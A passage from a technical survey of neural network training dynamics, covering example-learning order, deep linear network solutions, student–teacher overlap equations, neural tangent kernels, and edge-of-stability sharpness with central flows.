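Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, tested for such an order. They trained many copies of a network with different initial weights and minibatches, and after each epoch calculated the share of copies that classified each example correctly. On ImageNet, nearly all the copies were right about some images and nearly all were wrong about most others. If 27 copies were each 60 per cent accurate and their errors were independent, the chance that all 27 would get a particular image right would be about one in a million. As training continued, images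 moved from the group that nearly all the copies got wrong to the group that nearly all got right, and the networks rarely misclassified an image once they had learned it.

An example's accessibility score, used to compare architectures, is the share of network copies that classify it correctly, averaged over all epochs. Examples that networks learn early have high scores. The scores from two groups of ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, another convolutional network, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and the much less accurate AlexNet. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others. Copies trained on separate parts of a dataset also learned examples in a similar order, as did recurrent networks that sorted programming questions by language.

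This summary transfers well between networks. If you have the ranking from one set of networks and the current accuracy of another network, you can estimate which examples that network has already learned and which it will learn next. But you have to train the first set to get the ranking, and the ranking does not predict how long the next stage will take. Hacohen and colleagues also could not explain what makes an example easy. The same image could be easy in one dataset and hard in another.

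The order in which neural networks learn images depends on the learner as well as the images. AdaBoost, a method that adds up many simple classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 images in an order that had a correlation of only 0.35 with that of the networks. The correlation was 0.05 when AdaBoost worked from features computed by another trained network. However, AdaBoost is just one alternative to neural networks.

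Neural networks don't always learn examples in the same order. The shared order largely disappeared on artificial images of striped patches in 12 overlapping classes, and on points drawn from two heavily overlapping clouds. It also disappeared on natural images with random labels, although the networks still memorised all the labels. But Mao and colleagues found low-dimensional paths when they trained on random labels. The two random-label experiments used different networks and images, but together they suggest that networks can follow a low-dimensional path without sharing an order of examples.

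### Which statistics come first

A ranking applies to a particular dataset, so a more general summary would describe the kind of information the network uses at each stage. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) describes stochastic gradient descent as first learning an essentially linear classifier and then making it more complex. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) look at the statistics of the data. The mean image of each class is a first-order statistic. The covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together, are second-order, and higher orders involve larger groups of pixels. The order of a statistic is a property of the data, unlike the order of an interaction, which concerns how inputs combine to affect the network's output.

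They work out the sequence for a single neuron that separates two classes. The neuron passes the weighted sum of its inputs through a smooth function, which they expand in powers of that sum. The first term in the gradient pushes the weights towards m, the difference between the two class means. The second brings in the covariance matrix S within the classes and turns the weights towards S⁻¹m, Fisher's linear discriminant, which gives less weight to directions in which each class varies a lot. The third term adds nothing new. The fourth brings in fourth-order statistics, which correct for classes that don't follow a Gaussian distribution (the multidimensional version of a bell curve).

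In this example, the neuron's boundary between the classes stays a straight line throughout training, but its slope reflects more and more detailed statistics of the data. A network can therefore use more detailed statistics without its function becoming more complex.

This derivation is hard to extend even to two-layer networks, so the group experimented with artificial copies of CIFAR-10 instead. For the simplest copy, they drew each class's images from a Gaussian distribution that matched only the mean and covariances of the real images in that class. These images look like coloured noise with faint shapes. Two more copies came from image generators of increasing quality. The group trained an 18-layer residual network on each copy, starting from the same weights, and tested each trained network on real images.

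| Training images | Steps for which test accuracy matched training on real images |
|---|---|
| Gaussian copy | about 50 |
| Copy from the simpler generator | about 1,000 |
| Copy from the better generator | about 2,000 |

So for the first 50 steps, the network could have reached the same test accuracy by learning only from means and covariances. The same pattern appeared in a fully connected network, other convolutional networks and a transformer. It also appeared, and progressed faster, in a residual network pretrained on ImageNet, so small random initial weights are not the only cause.

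The evidence is strongest for the claim that networks learn means and covariances first. Refinetti and colleagues could not build a clean series of copies of the data that added one order of statistics at a time, because no distribution has, for example, correct statistics up to the third order and zeros for all higher orders. The better generators differ in many ways at once. Under the study's standard settings, 2,000 steps cover only about five of the 200 passes through the data. Two networks with equal accuracy can also be right about different images. Refinetti and colleagues call for finer comparisons, and they left ImageNet and language for later work.

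*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) adds two direct tests of which statistics a network uses. One uses optimal transport to give data chosen statistics while changing the data as little as possible. The other uses data that have the chosen statistics but are otherwise as random as possible. The results again support the view that networks learn simpler statistics before more complex ones. The paper also extends the idea to text by proving that the frequencies of n-grams, which are short sequences of words or word fragments, are equivalent to statistical moments such as means and covariances.

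During training, language models get better at predicting artificial text that has only low-order statistics, then worse, then better again. They therefore don't just add complex statistics to the simple ones they have already learned. The paper attributes the late recovery to in-context learning, in which a model uses the earlier part of a text to work out what kind of text it is.

*Probing Geometry of Next Token Prediction Using Cumulant Expansion* (2025) also reports growing complexity in language models, but it measures their outputs. The spread, asymmetry and higher-order statistics of the scores that a model gives to possible next text fragments all rise during training and then level off. The paper takes this as evidence that the model is learning higher-order correlations in the data. The measurement doesn't establish that, because scores can become more spread out and uneven as a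 model grows more confident, whatever statistics it has learned. A better test would be to change the statistics of the training text one order at a time, as the Gaussian copy did for images.

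## Models of training whose equations close on a few quantities

Many networks learn the same images first, but no one can use that order to calculate the next stage of training. In some simplified models, theorists can calculate what happens next, because the update rule yields equations in which a few quantities determine their own later values. Deriving these equations always requires assumptions about the data, the starting weights or the size of the network, and practical training usually violates several of them.

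### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network has several layers with no nonlinear functions between them. With one hidden layer, its output is y = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of the two layers. The product W₂W₁ is a single matrix, so the extra layer adds nothing to what the network can compute, but it changes how the network learns because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights of the other.

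Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the gradient flow of such a network for whitened inputs, which all have the same variance and are uncorrelated with one another. The flow then depends on the data only through one matrix, Σ, which records how strongly each output goes with each input:

τW₁′ = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁) and τW₂′ = (Σ − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ,

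where τ is one divided by the learning rate. The singular value decomposition splits Σ into modes,

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern across the inputs, each u is a pattern across the outputs, and the strength s measures how closely the two go together. The input patterns are at right angles to one another, and so are the output patterns.

The solution also needs a special start, in which every mode has its own direction r in the hidden layer, at right angles to the directions of the other modes. For each mode, W₁ then contains a term b·rvᵀ and W₂ a term a·urᵀ. In the product W₂W₁, all the cross terms between different modes vanish, and what remains is ab·uvᵀ for each mode. Putting this into the flow gives

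τa′ = b(s − ab) and τb′ = a(s − ab),

with no term that mixes one mode with another. Each mode behaves like its own copy of the two-weight network, with s as the target. If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and the product p = ab follows

τp′ = 2p(s − p).

A small p grows exponentially, and the growth slows as p approaches s. The full solution is an S-shaped curve,

p(t) = s / (1 + (s/p₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ)),

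which reaches half its final height at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/p₀ − 1).

The example task has two modes, with strengths s = 3 and s = 1. Both start at p₀ = 0.001, and τ = 1. The loss in the table is half the sum, over the two modes, of the squared difference between p and s.

| Time | Mode of strength 3 | Mode of strength 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.356 | 0.007 | 3.99 |
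| 2 | 2.946 | 0.052 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3.000 | 0.288 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.000 | 0.749 | 0.03 |

The strong mode is half learned at time 1.33 and the weak one at 3.45. The loss falls steeply while the strong mode grows, then slowly until the weak mode is large enough to affect it noticeably, although the update rule is the same throughout. Starting both modes ten times smaller delays the strong one by 0.38 and the weak one by 1.15, so smaller initial weights lengthen the time between the stages.

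With L weight matrices instead of two, all contributing equally, the growth equation becomes τp′ = Lp^(2−2/L)(s − p). For three matrices and the same starting product, the half-learning times rise to about 3.1 and 9.1. Saxe and colleagues used the equation to predict that the learning time should level off at great depth if each network is trained at its best learning rate. They found this leveling off when they trained linear networks of 3 to 100 layers on handwritten digits from aligned starts.

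A network with 1,000 units in each of its three layers has two million weights. Under these conditions, if the task has only two modes and the weights for everything else start at zero, two numbers reproduce the network's function exactly, and their current values are enough to predict their later ones. But much of this simplicity depends on the initial weights. If they are random, different modes compete for the same directions in the hidden layer, and the equations no longer separate.

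Saxe and colleagues tested how much this matters with 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features drawn from a branching tree of categories. A linear network that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves fairly well, though the competition delayed it somewhat. So did a network with the S-shaped tanh function in its hidden units. They warned that the tanh result probably depends on the task. A tanh unit is nearly linear when its input is small, so the solution may hold early in training and fail later.

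The review *Neural networks* (2023) reports that deep linear networks also qualitatively reproduce how children learn to distinguish categories, including how they gradually divide broad categories into narrower ones. The order of learning therefore carries over from these models better than its timing. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) builds a theory from linear modules in an attempt to extend the calculations to ReLU networks. A ReLU network is linear across inputs that activate the same units, but training can change which units an input activates.

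### A student network and its teacher

A different model keeps the nonlinear functions and simplifies the data. A fixed network, the teacher, labels random inputs, and a second network, the student, learns from the labels. In the version that Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, solved, each network has N inputs and one hidden layer, and its output is the sum of its hidden units' responses. Write Jᵢ for the weights into student unit i and Bₙ for those into teacher unit n. The summary consists of overlaps:

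- Qᵢₖ = Jᵢ·Jₖ compares two student units, and Qᵢᵢ is the squared length of one unit's weights.
- Rᵢₙ = Jᵢ·Bₙ compares a student unit with a teacher unit.

Physicists call such quantities order parameters because they describe the state of a large system, as magnetisation does for a magnet. The overlaps among teacher units also affect the dynamics, but they stay constant.

The overlaps suffice because the outputs depend on an input ξ only through the sums xᵢ = Jᵢ·ξ for the student and yₙ = Bₙ·ξ for the teacher. When ξ has many independent random components, these sums follow a joint Gaussian distribution whose covariances are the overlaps. The average of any function of these sums, including the expected error, therefore depends only on the overlaps.

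Each example changes the weights Jᵢ by (η/N)δᵢξ, where δᵢ is the student's error multiplied by the slope of unit i's response. The overlap between two student units then changes by

(η/N)(δᵢxₖ + δₖxᵢ) + (η/N)²δᵢδₖ|ξ|².

Since |ξ|² is about N, both terms are of order 1/N. Over many steps the random parts average out, and the overlaps follow smooth equations. With ⟨ ⟩ for the average over inputs and α for the number of examples divided by N, these are

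dRᵢₙ/dα = η⟨δᵢyₙ⟩ and dQᵢₖ/dα = η⟨δᵢxₖ + δₖxᵢ⟩ + η²⟨δᵢδₖ⟩.

The last term comes from the noise of learning from one example at a time, so gradient flow would not have it. The term remains no matter how large N is.

A student and a teacher with three hidden units each have 15 changing overlaps, six among the student's units and nine between the student's units and the teacher's. The number is still 15 whether the student has 100 inputs and 300 weights or a million inputs and three million weights.

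Saad and Solla followed this case at a learning rate of 0.1, with teacher units whose weight vectors were at right angles to one another and had length 1. The error fell quickly and then stayed almost level for a long time. On this plateau, every student unit had about the same overlap with every teacher unit, close to 1/√15 or 0.26, so the student units had all learned the same blend of the teacher's units. For small learning rates, the theory predicts a plateau error of 0.0203, about 96 per cent lower than the error of 0.5 for a student with all its weights at zero.

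The plateau ends because it is unstable. If a student unit resembles one teacher unit slightly more than the others, the difference grows exponentially. Each student unit then specialises in one teacher unit, so its overlap with that unit rises, its overlaps with the rest fade, and the error drops towards zero. Which student unit pairs with which teacher unit depends on tiny initial differences, but the final error is the same for every pairing because the pairings differ only in the order of the neurons.

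The timing is more sensitive. At a learning rate of 0.1, Saad and Solla's formula implies that the difference grows by a factor of e each time α rises by about 217. Making the initial differences 1,000 times smaller therefore lengthens the plateau by about 1,500 units of α, or 1.2 million examples for a network with 784 inputs. Even though the equations close, predicting when learning will resume requires knowing the initial overlaps precisely enough to tell very small values apart.

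### How accurate the overlap equations are

In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) made the physicists' argument rigorous. They proved that over any fixed range of α, the expected gap between the actual overlaps and the solution of the equations is at most C/√N, where C depends on the length of the run but not on N. The proof requires a fresh Gaussian input at every step, a fixed number of hidden units, and a smooth, bounded response function, which excludes ReLU. In an experiment with 784 inputs and four teacher units, the error in a single training run closely matched the equations.

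One can use the equations to ask what happens if the student has more hidden units than it needs. Suppose the teacher has M units, the student has L extra ones, and the labels contain a little noise of variance σ². If only the first layer learns, and the learning rate is small, the final error is approximately

(σ²η/2π)(L + M/√3).

With four teacher units, giving the student four more units than it needs makes the error 2.7 times as large. The extra units have no teacher unit to match, so they fit the noise. But when both layers of the same kind of network learned, the error stayed level or fell as the student grew. Goldt and colleagues take this as evidence that stochastic gradient descent alone doesn't determine how well a large network generalises.

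A newer calculation, *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025), covers a much wider range of sizes, from students with ten hidden units to students with a million. The plateau ends when a suitably scaled amount of data reaches about 2π, and beyond that point the error curves for ten and a million units coincide. This is good evidence that the description holds across sizes, though only within one kind of network and task.

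Reusing examples is a greater obstacle. In *Dynamics of learning with restricted training sets*, Coolen and Saad (2000) considered a student trained repeatedly on a set of examples whose size is proportional to N. The weights become correlated with these examples, and the sums xᵢ no longer follow a Gaussian distribution, so the overlaps no longer determine the averages in the equations. They had to use a more elaborate theory from the physics of disordered materials, in which the training set serves as the fixed disorder.

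### A general condition, and the effect of noise

Ben Arous and colleagues give a condition that covers many such models at once. Choose a list of statistics u, and calculate the mean and the covariance of its change in one step on a fresh example, both divided by the learning rate. The list closes if, as the number of parameters grows, both quantities approach functions of u alone. Some further conditions keep the gradients and the statistics from varying too wildly. The statistics then follow

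du = h(u)dt + √Σ(u) dB,

where h is the limit of the mean change, Σ is now the limit of the covariance, and B is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk.

The result depends on how the learning rate shrinks as the number of parameters n grows. If the learning rate shrinks fast enough, the statistics follow gradient flow on the expected loss. At one critical scaling, proportional to 1/n in several of the paper's examples, the noise adds a correction to h. The η² term in the student–teacher equations is such a correction.

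Their simplest example is the recovery of a hidden direction v from noisy matrices λvvᵀ + W, where λ is the strength of the signal and W is fresh random noise in every example. The parameters form a single vector x. Two statistics are enough: m = x·v, and r², the squared length of the rest of x. With a learning rate of c/n, they follow

m′ = 4m(λ − m² − r²) and (r²)′ = −8(m² + r²)(r² − c).

If c is close to zero, r² shrinks to near zero and x ends up pointing along v or −v. At larger c, the noise keeps r² at c, and m² settles at λ − c. For λ = 1.2, the hidden direction v accounts for only a sixth of the squared length of x when c = 1, compared with eleven-twelfths when c = 0.1. If λ is less than c, m decays to zero. Gradient flow would align x with v or −v in all of these cases, provided x starts with some overlap with v.

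These equations still miss how learning begins. A random start has an overlap m of about 1/√n, which vanishes as n grows, and the equation for m then predicts that it stays at zero for ever. To see the escape, Ben Arous and his co-authors magnify the overlap to z = √n·m. For c = 1, once r² has settled, z follows

dz = 4(λ − 1)z dt + 2√2 dB.

Here z follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull towards zero or a push away from it. When λ is below 1, z keeps returning to zero. When λ is above 1, z moves away from zero, and the network is expected to find v after a number of steps proportional to n ln n. Whether x ends up along v or opposite to it is random. Near such a point the summary is still closed, but it gives only the probabilities of what happens next.

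In *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks*, Rangriz (2025) finds that the direction of this force depends on the information exponent, roughly the lowest power of m that appears in the expected loss. With an exponent of three or more, the noise process always returns to its starting point. With an exponent of two, it can either return to that point or move away from it. In phase retrieval, which means recovering a signal from measurements that lack its sign, the learning rate and the noise level determine which happens.

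Closed equations can also give the probability that a training run fails. Ben Arous and his colleagues need 22 statistics to describe how a two-layer network with four hidden units learns a noisy version of XOR, a task in which the class depends on whether two features agree. Their equations imply that a random start leads to a poor classifier with probability 29/32. This probability falls to zero as the hidden layer widens.

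Widening the hidden layer also adds quantities to track, because every pair of hidden units has its own overlap. Four units have 10 overlaps among themselves, including each unit's squared length, and 1,000 units have 500,500. Goldt and colleagues reduced their equations to eight by treating groups of units as interchangeable. Without such a symmetry, overlaps compactly summarize only narrow networks with many inputs.

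### Infinitely wide networks

When a hidden layer has very many neurons, one can try to describe the population instead of its members. Consider a network with n hidden neurons and the output

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ aᵢφ(wᵢ·x),

where φ is the nonlinear function. The weights start with random signs, so the sum is typically about √n in size, and dividing by √n keeps the output steady as the network widens. To change the output by 1, training has to change each aᵢ by only about 1/√n, since each neuron then contributes 1/n and there are n of them. With 10,000 neurons, weights of size 1 move by about 0.01.

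Because the weights move so little, the output is almost a linear function of their changes. A gradient step on one example x₁ alters the output for another example x₂ in proportion to

K(x₁, x₂) = ∇f(x₁)·∇f(x₂),

where the gradients are taken with respect to the weights. This is the neural tangent kernel. In the infinite limit it keeps its initial value throughout training and no longer depends on the seed. For the squared error, the training errors then follow the same closed equation as in Mao and colleagues' linear model, with the neural tangent kernel in place of the dot products between inputs.

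The equation requires all the constants in K as well as the errors. With 50,000 examples, K has 2.5 billion entries for a single output. Theorists can often work with its leading eigenvectors instead. Simon and colleagues report that the theory also accurately predicts the average error on new examples, if one knows how the data are distributed.

But these networks don't learn features. Their hidden-layer signals for a given input barely change during training, so they have to build their outputs from their random initial features. Simon and his co-authors point out that the theory therefore often overestimates how many examples a network needs. They call this regime "lazy", a term from Chizat and colleagues, and repeat that group's experiment in which a student with 200 hidden ReLU units learned from a teacher with three. When they multiplied the student's output by a large factor, its weights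 hardly moved even as the loss fell. With a small factor, the weights grew and gathered around the teacher's three directions.

Dividing the output by n instead of √n has the same effect as the small factor. Each weight must now change by an amount that doesn't shrink with n, so even an infinitely wide network can learn features. The maximal update parameterisation, which lets engineers reuse learning rates across widths, extends this scaling to deep networks.

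In a two-layer network of this kind, each neuron affects the others only through the output, which is an average over all the neurons. The distribution of the neurons' weights therefore determines how each neuron's weights change next. This mean-field description is closed, but it tracks a whole distribution rather than a few numbers. For neurons with 784 inputs, even a crude histogram with two bins per weight would have about 10^236 cells.

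*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews dynamical mean-field theory, which extends the analysis to deeper networks. Its correlation functions measure how similar a layer's signals are for any two examples at any two times. Researchers solve the theory by guessing these functions, calculating how typical neurons would respond, and revising the guess until it agrees with the response. With 100 examples and 1,000 training steps, each layer has about 10 billion combinations of two examples and two times. The next values also depend on the whole history, so the equations don't close on the present correlations alone.

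### Finite networks and real data

Practical training breaks most of the assumptions behind these results. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, engineers reuse their training examples, and the layers of a deep nonlinear network don't split a task into independent modes. One can therefore argue that the equations close only because theorists have left out everything that would prevent it.

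Simon and colleagues offer a partial reply, the Discretization Hypothesis, which proposes that most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones, much as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. On this view, finite width reduces accuracy somewhat but saves computation, and the infinite network is simpler to study. They acknowledge that no one has yet stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it. They say that a general benefit of finite size that one couldn't get in any other way would refute it.

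Goldt and colleagues' bound gives the hypothesis some support in one model, where the error of the limit shrinks as 1/√N. But the hypothesis is about size, so the objection about data still stands. If describing an infinite network's training on real images takes billions of numbers, a good finite approximation will be no easier to summarise. The proposed refutation also concerns performance, and a finite network could perform slightly worse than its limit, as the hypothesis predicts, yet still learn things in a different order.

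Theorists also have to choose which limit to use as an approximation. If width goes to infinity while the dataset stays fixed, the network can fit its training data perfectly, and the theory no longer shows how the loss depends on model size. To study that, theorists have to let the model and the dataset grow together. For residual networks, they can multiply each layer's contribution by 1/depth or by 1/√depth. As the number of layers grows, the signal changes smoothly from layer to layer under 1/depth scaling and wanders randomly under 1/√depth scaling. Simon and colleagues cite Dey and colleagues (2025), who found that the two choices lead to qualitatively different solutions in transformers. Simon and colleagues say it isn't yet clear which limit matters more.

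The other recent tests they cite are more favourable, but each covers only part of training. Malladi and colleagues (2023) and Ren and Sutherland (2025) found signs that a language model is nearly linear in its weights during fine-tuning, which is when a fixed kernel should work. This is plausible because the model already has useful features before fine-tuning. A fixed kernel is a poor candidate for pre-training, which has to create those features. Karkada and colleagues (2025) applied the kernel theory to realistic data and used it to explain why networks tend to learn simple functions.

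Mao and colleagues ran a harder test by comparing whole prediction paths, and linear models matched deep networks only roughly. Simon and colleagues say that each solvable nonlinear model captures part of real learning and that no common framework joins them. Huang and Deng describe the effects of finite width and finite data as the main frontier. They add that even the change from lazy training to feature learning may be sharp in one model and gradual in another.

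## Sharpness and the averaged path of the optimiser

The overlap equations need simple data, and the fixed-kernel equations need very wide networks. Another line of research makes no assumptions about the data and few about the architecture. It studies only how the curvature of the loss limits the steps that gradient descent can take. It summarises that curvature with a single number, the sharpness, and researchers can often use the learning rate alone to predict the value at which the sharpness will settle.

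### The stability threshold

Take a loss with one weight, L = ½λx², where λ is the curvature and the minimum is at x = 0. One step of gradient descent multiplies the error x by 1 − ηλ, the same factor that governs the gap between two nearby runs. If λ is larger than 2/η, the error therefore grows and changes sign at every step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold is 20, and curvatures just below and just above it lead to opposite results:

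| Step | Error at curvature 19 | Error at curvature 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 2.59 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 117 |

For a quadratic loss with many weights, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. The sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, so it is the first to cross the threshold. A quadratic function approximates a network's loss near any given point. Standard analyses therefore assume that the sharpness stays below 2/η throughout training, which would make the loss fall at every step.

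### Training at the threshold

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that the sharpness of real networks reaches the threshold during training. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using every image at each step to avoid minibatch noise. The sharpness rose steadily, which they call progressive sharpening, and at a learning rate of 0.01 it reached the threshold of 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, as the quadratic approximation predicts, and the loss jumped about 215 steps later.

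The oscillation didn't keep growing, although the quadratic approximation predicts that it will. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell over long stretches, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η. This regime is known as the edge of stability. The learning rate was limiting the sharpness. Cutting the learning rate partway through a run raised the threshold from 200 to 300, and the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near the new threshold.

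The same pattern appeared in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks with various activation functions, residual and VGG networks trained on all of CIFAR-10, a transformer trained on Wikipedia text, a deep linear network, and a small network trained to fit a curve. With cross-entropy loss, however, the sharpness usually dropped at the end of training, because this loss is nearly flat where the network is confident and correct.

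A small enough learning rate would avoid the edge, but training could take many more steps. In a VGG network trained by a close approximation to gradient flow, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay below the threshold, gradient descent would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,600 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, which takes training to the edge, 329 steps were enough.

While sharpness was below the threshold, many of the networks followed nearly the same path at every learning rate, but at different speeds. For these networks, a single run with very small steps can be used to predict when runs at larger learning rates will reach the threshold. This didn't work for the transformer or the deep linear network, whose paths departed from gradient flow before sharpness reached the threshold.

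At the edge of stability, the sharpness hardly changes, so it is easy to predict but can't be used to tell how much the network has learned. The same is true of the conserved imbalance in the two-weight network.

### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

A loss with two variables shows why the oscillation doesn't grow without limit:

L(x, s) = ½sx² − αs.

This describes a valley. The distance from the valley floor is x, and s is both the position along the valley and the curvature of its walls. The floor slopes down with steepness α as s grows, so the valley becomes narrower as it descends. One step of gradient descent gives

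x → (1 − ηs)x and s → s + η(α − ½x²).

While x is small, the sharpness is almost exactly s, and the run goes through a cycle:

1. The network moves down the valley, and s rises by about ηα per step.
2. When s passes 2/η, x changes sign at every step and grows.
3. When x² exceeds 2α, the term ½x² outweighs α, and s starts to fall.
4. When s drops below 2/η, x shrinks, and the cycle can begin again.

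The third stage happens because a network high on the valley's wall can lower its loss by moving to where the valley is wider. Suppose η = 0.1 and α = 0.02, and the run begins with s = 20 and x = 0.02. If we treat the steps as continuous, the size of x swings between 0.02 and about 0.51, and s between about 19.73 and 20.27.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, derived this cycle for general loss functions. Let the network be a distance x from a reference point θ̄ along the sharpest direction u, and write S for the sharpness. The gradient there is approximately

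∇L(θ̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(θ̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(θ̄).

The middle term changes sign with x and produces the oscillation. The last term comes from the third derivative of the loss, which measures how the curvature changes as the weights move. Since x² is positive on both sides of the valley, this term does not change sign. Gradient descent moves against it, towards lower sharpness.

In the general equations, α becomes −∇L·∇S, the rate at which gradient flow raises the sharpness, and β = |∇S|² multiplies ½x². If α and β are constant, x and the sharpness form a closed system with the same mathematics as a predator-prey model. In a network, however, α and β change with the weights, and calculating them requires the weights.

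Training can still reduce the loss in directions that don't raise the sharpness. Damian and colleagues show that the network's path stays close to that of constrained gradient descent, which moves back to the nearest stable point whenever a step takes the sharpness above 2/η. Their proof assumes that gradient flow would keep raising the sharpness and that only one eigenvalue is near the threshold.

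### Averaging out the oscillation

Several eigenvalues often reach the threshold, in which case the oscillations along their directions affect one another and the motion can become chaotic. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) therefore derives an equation for the average path, called a central flow, rather than predicting individual oscillations.

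With one oscillating direction, the derivation is short. Over a few steps, x averages to zero, so the middle term of the gradient cancels. The average of x², written σ², does not. The averaged gradient is therefore ∇L + ½σ²∇S, and the path follows

dθ/dt = −η[∇L(θ) + ½σ²∇S(θ)],

where one unit of t corresponds to one step of training. This is gradient flow with a penalty on sharpness. To find σ², they use the observation that the sharpness stays at 2/η. Only one value balances the rise from progressive sharpening against the fall from oscillation:

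σ² = −2(∇L·∇S)/|∇S|².

In the valley example, this gives σ² = 2α = 0.04, so the typical oscillation is 0.2. The cycle gives the same σ², because s returns to its starting value only if ½x² averages α over the cycle.

The complete central flow handles any number of oscillating directions. While every eigenvalue is below 2/η, it is ordinary gradient flow. When several eigenvalues reach 2/η, the covariance matrix Σ of the oscillations replaces the single variance σ². The flow also gives the average training loss, which is the loss at the averaged weights plus tr(Σ)/η, where tr(Σ) is the total variance of the oscillations. The loss along the central flow never rises, even when the measured loss jumps up and down.

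The group compared the central flow with measured training paths for three image networks (a convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer) and three sequence models (a transformer, an LSTM and Mamba). The image networks trained on part of CIFAR-10, and the sequence models learned to sort. In the vision transformer, one eigenvalue reached the threshold around step 2,900 and a second around step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the real weights throughout, while gradient flow moved further and further away. The central flow also closely predicted the size of each oscillation and the smoothed loss curve.

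The match was worse at large learning rates, after very large spikes, and in networks with activation functions that bend abruptly, such as ReLU. It was also generally worse with cross-entropy than with squared error. The derivation is informal, so these experiments are the main evidence for the equation.

### What the learning rate does

The central flow separates two effects of the learning rate in gradient descent. A larger rate moves the network faster, and it also lowers the limit on sharpness, which restricts the network to a smaller part of weight space. Doubling the rate from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the limit from 200 to 100. Two runs with different learning rates that have both reached their sharpness limits can therefore take different paths as well as move at different speeds.

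Cohen, Damian and colleagues also derived central flows for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and for a simplified version. RMSProp adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. The simplified version uses one adjustable step size for all the weights. At the edge of stability, its oscillations keep that step size near 2/S, the largest stable value, although the optimiser never calculates the sharpness S.

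In this simplified optimiser, raising the learning rate setting strengthens the sharpness penalty without directly changing the actual step size at the edge of stability. This often slows training at first, but training tends to speed up later, when the network reaches flatter regions where the optimiser can take larger steps. When the group removed the penalty from the flow but kept the rule for the step size, the loss fell more slowly in the long run. They found that the penalty also helped in full RMSProp.

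### What the average leaves out

The central flow replaces the detailed oscillations with their average size and direction, but it keeps every weight. For a network with 25 million weights, the flow is a path through 25 million dimensions. It therefore simplifies how training unfolds over time without reducing the number of coordinates, except that a few directions are enough to describe the oscillations.

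For gradient descent, the current averaged weights alone determine where the flow goes next. RMSProp's flow must also track a running average of the squared gradient for each weight, which doubles the number of coordinates. Where the approximation works, the network's predictions along the flow generally match those in real training.

Predicting a training run by calculating the flow takes more computation than training the network. The calculation requires repeated estimates of the sharpest directions and of how their curvature changes, so the experiments used small networks and datasets. The equation can still explain why a larger learning rate leads to flatter regions.

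### Minibatches and momentum

With minibatches, the sharpness of the full loss need not settle at 2/η or any other fixed value. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that small minibatches kept it lower. An example with one weight, x, suggests why. Suppose half the minibatches have curvature 1 and half have curvature 35, all with their minimum at x = 0. The average curvature is 18, which is below 2/η = 20 at a learning rate of 0.1, so full-batch training is stable. But a step on the first kind of minibatch multiplies x by 0.9 and a step on the second multiplies it by −2.5, so one step on each leaves x 2.25 times as far from the minimum.

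In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) propose a different measure for minibatch training called batch sharpness, which is the average curvature of each minibatch's loss along that minibatch's own gradient. They find that training becomes unstable when batch sharpness reaches 2/η, even if the ordinary sharpness is lower. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) reports that minibatch training with momentum also runs at an edge of stability, but that the limit depends on the batch size.

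Momentum carries part of the previous steps into the next one. In full-batch training, its usual form raises the threshold from 2/η to (2 + 2β)/η, where β is the share carried over. At β = 0.9, this is 3.8/η, and Cohen, Kaur and colleagues saw the sharpness level off at the predicted values. Adam multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β, or 0.1, which makes the threshold ten times as high. It also rescales the step for each weight, so the threshold applies to the preconditioned sharpness, which accounts for this rescaling. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) found that this quantity settled at 38/η for full-batch Adam. The ordinary sharpness can keep rising meanwhile, as *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out.

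The threshold thus applies to other optimisers only if one changes both its value and the kind of curvature one measures. The central flow, introduced in 2024, doesn't yet cover minibatch training or momentum. Cohen, Damian and colleagues say it isn't clear that minibatch training oscillates around any single smooth path, though an equation might still predict the loss curve or the network's outputs.

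### Language models

Measuring the Hessian's largest eigenvalue takes a lot of computation for a large language model. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) proposes a quantity that takes less, called critical sharpness. It uses the direction of the optimiser's next update and needs fewer than ten evaluations of the network.

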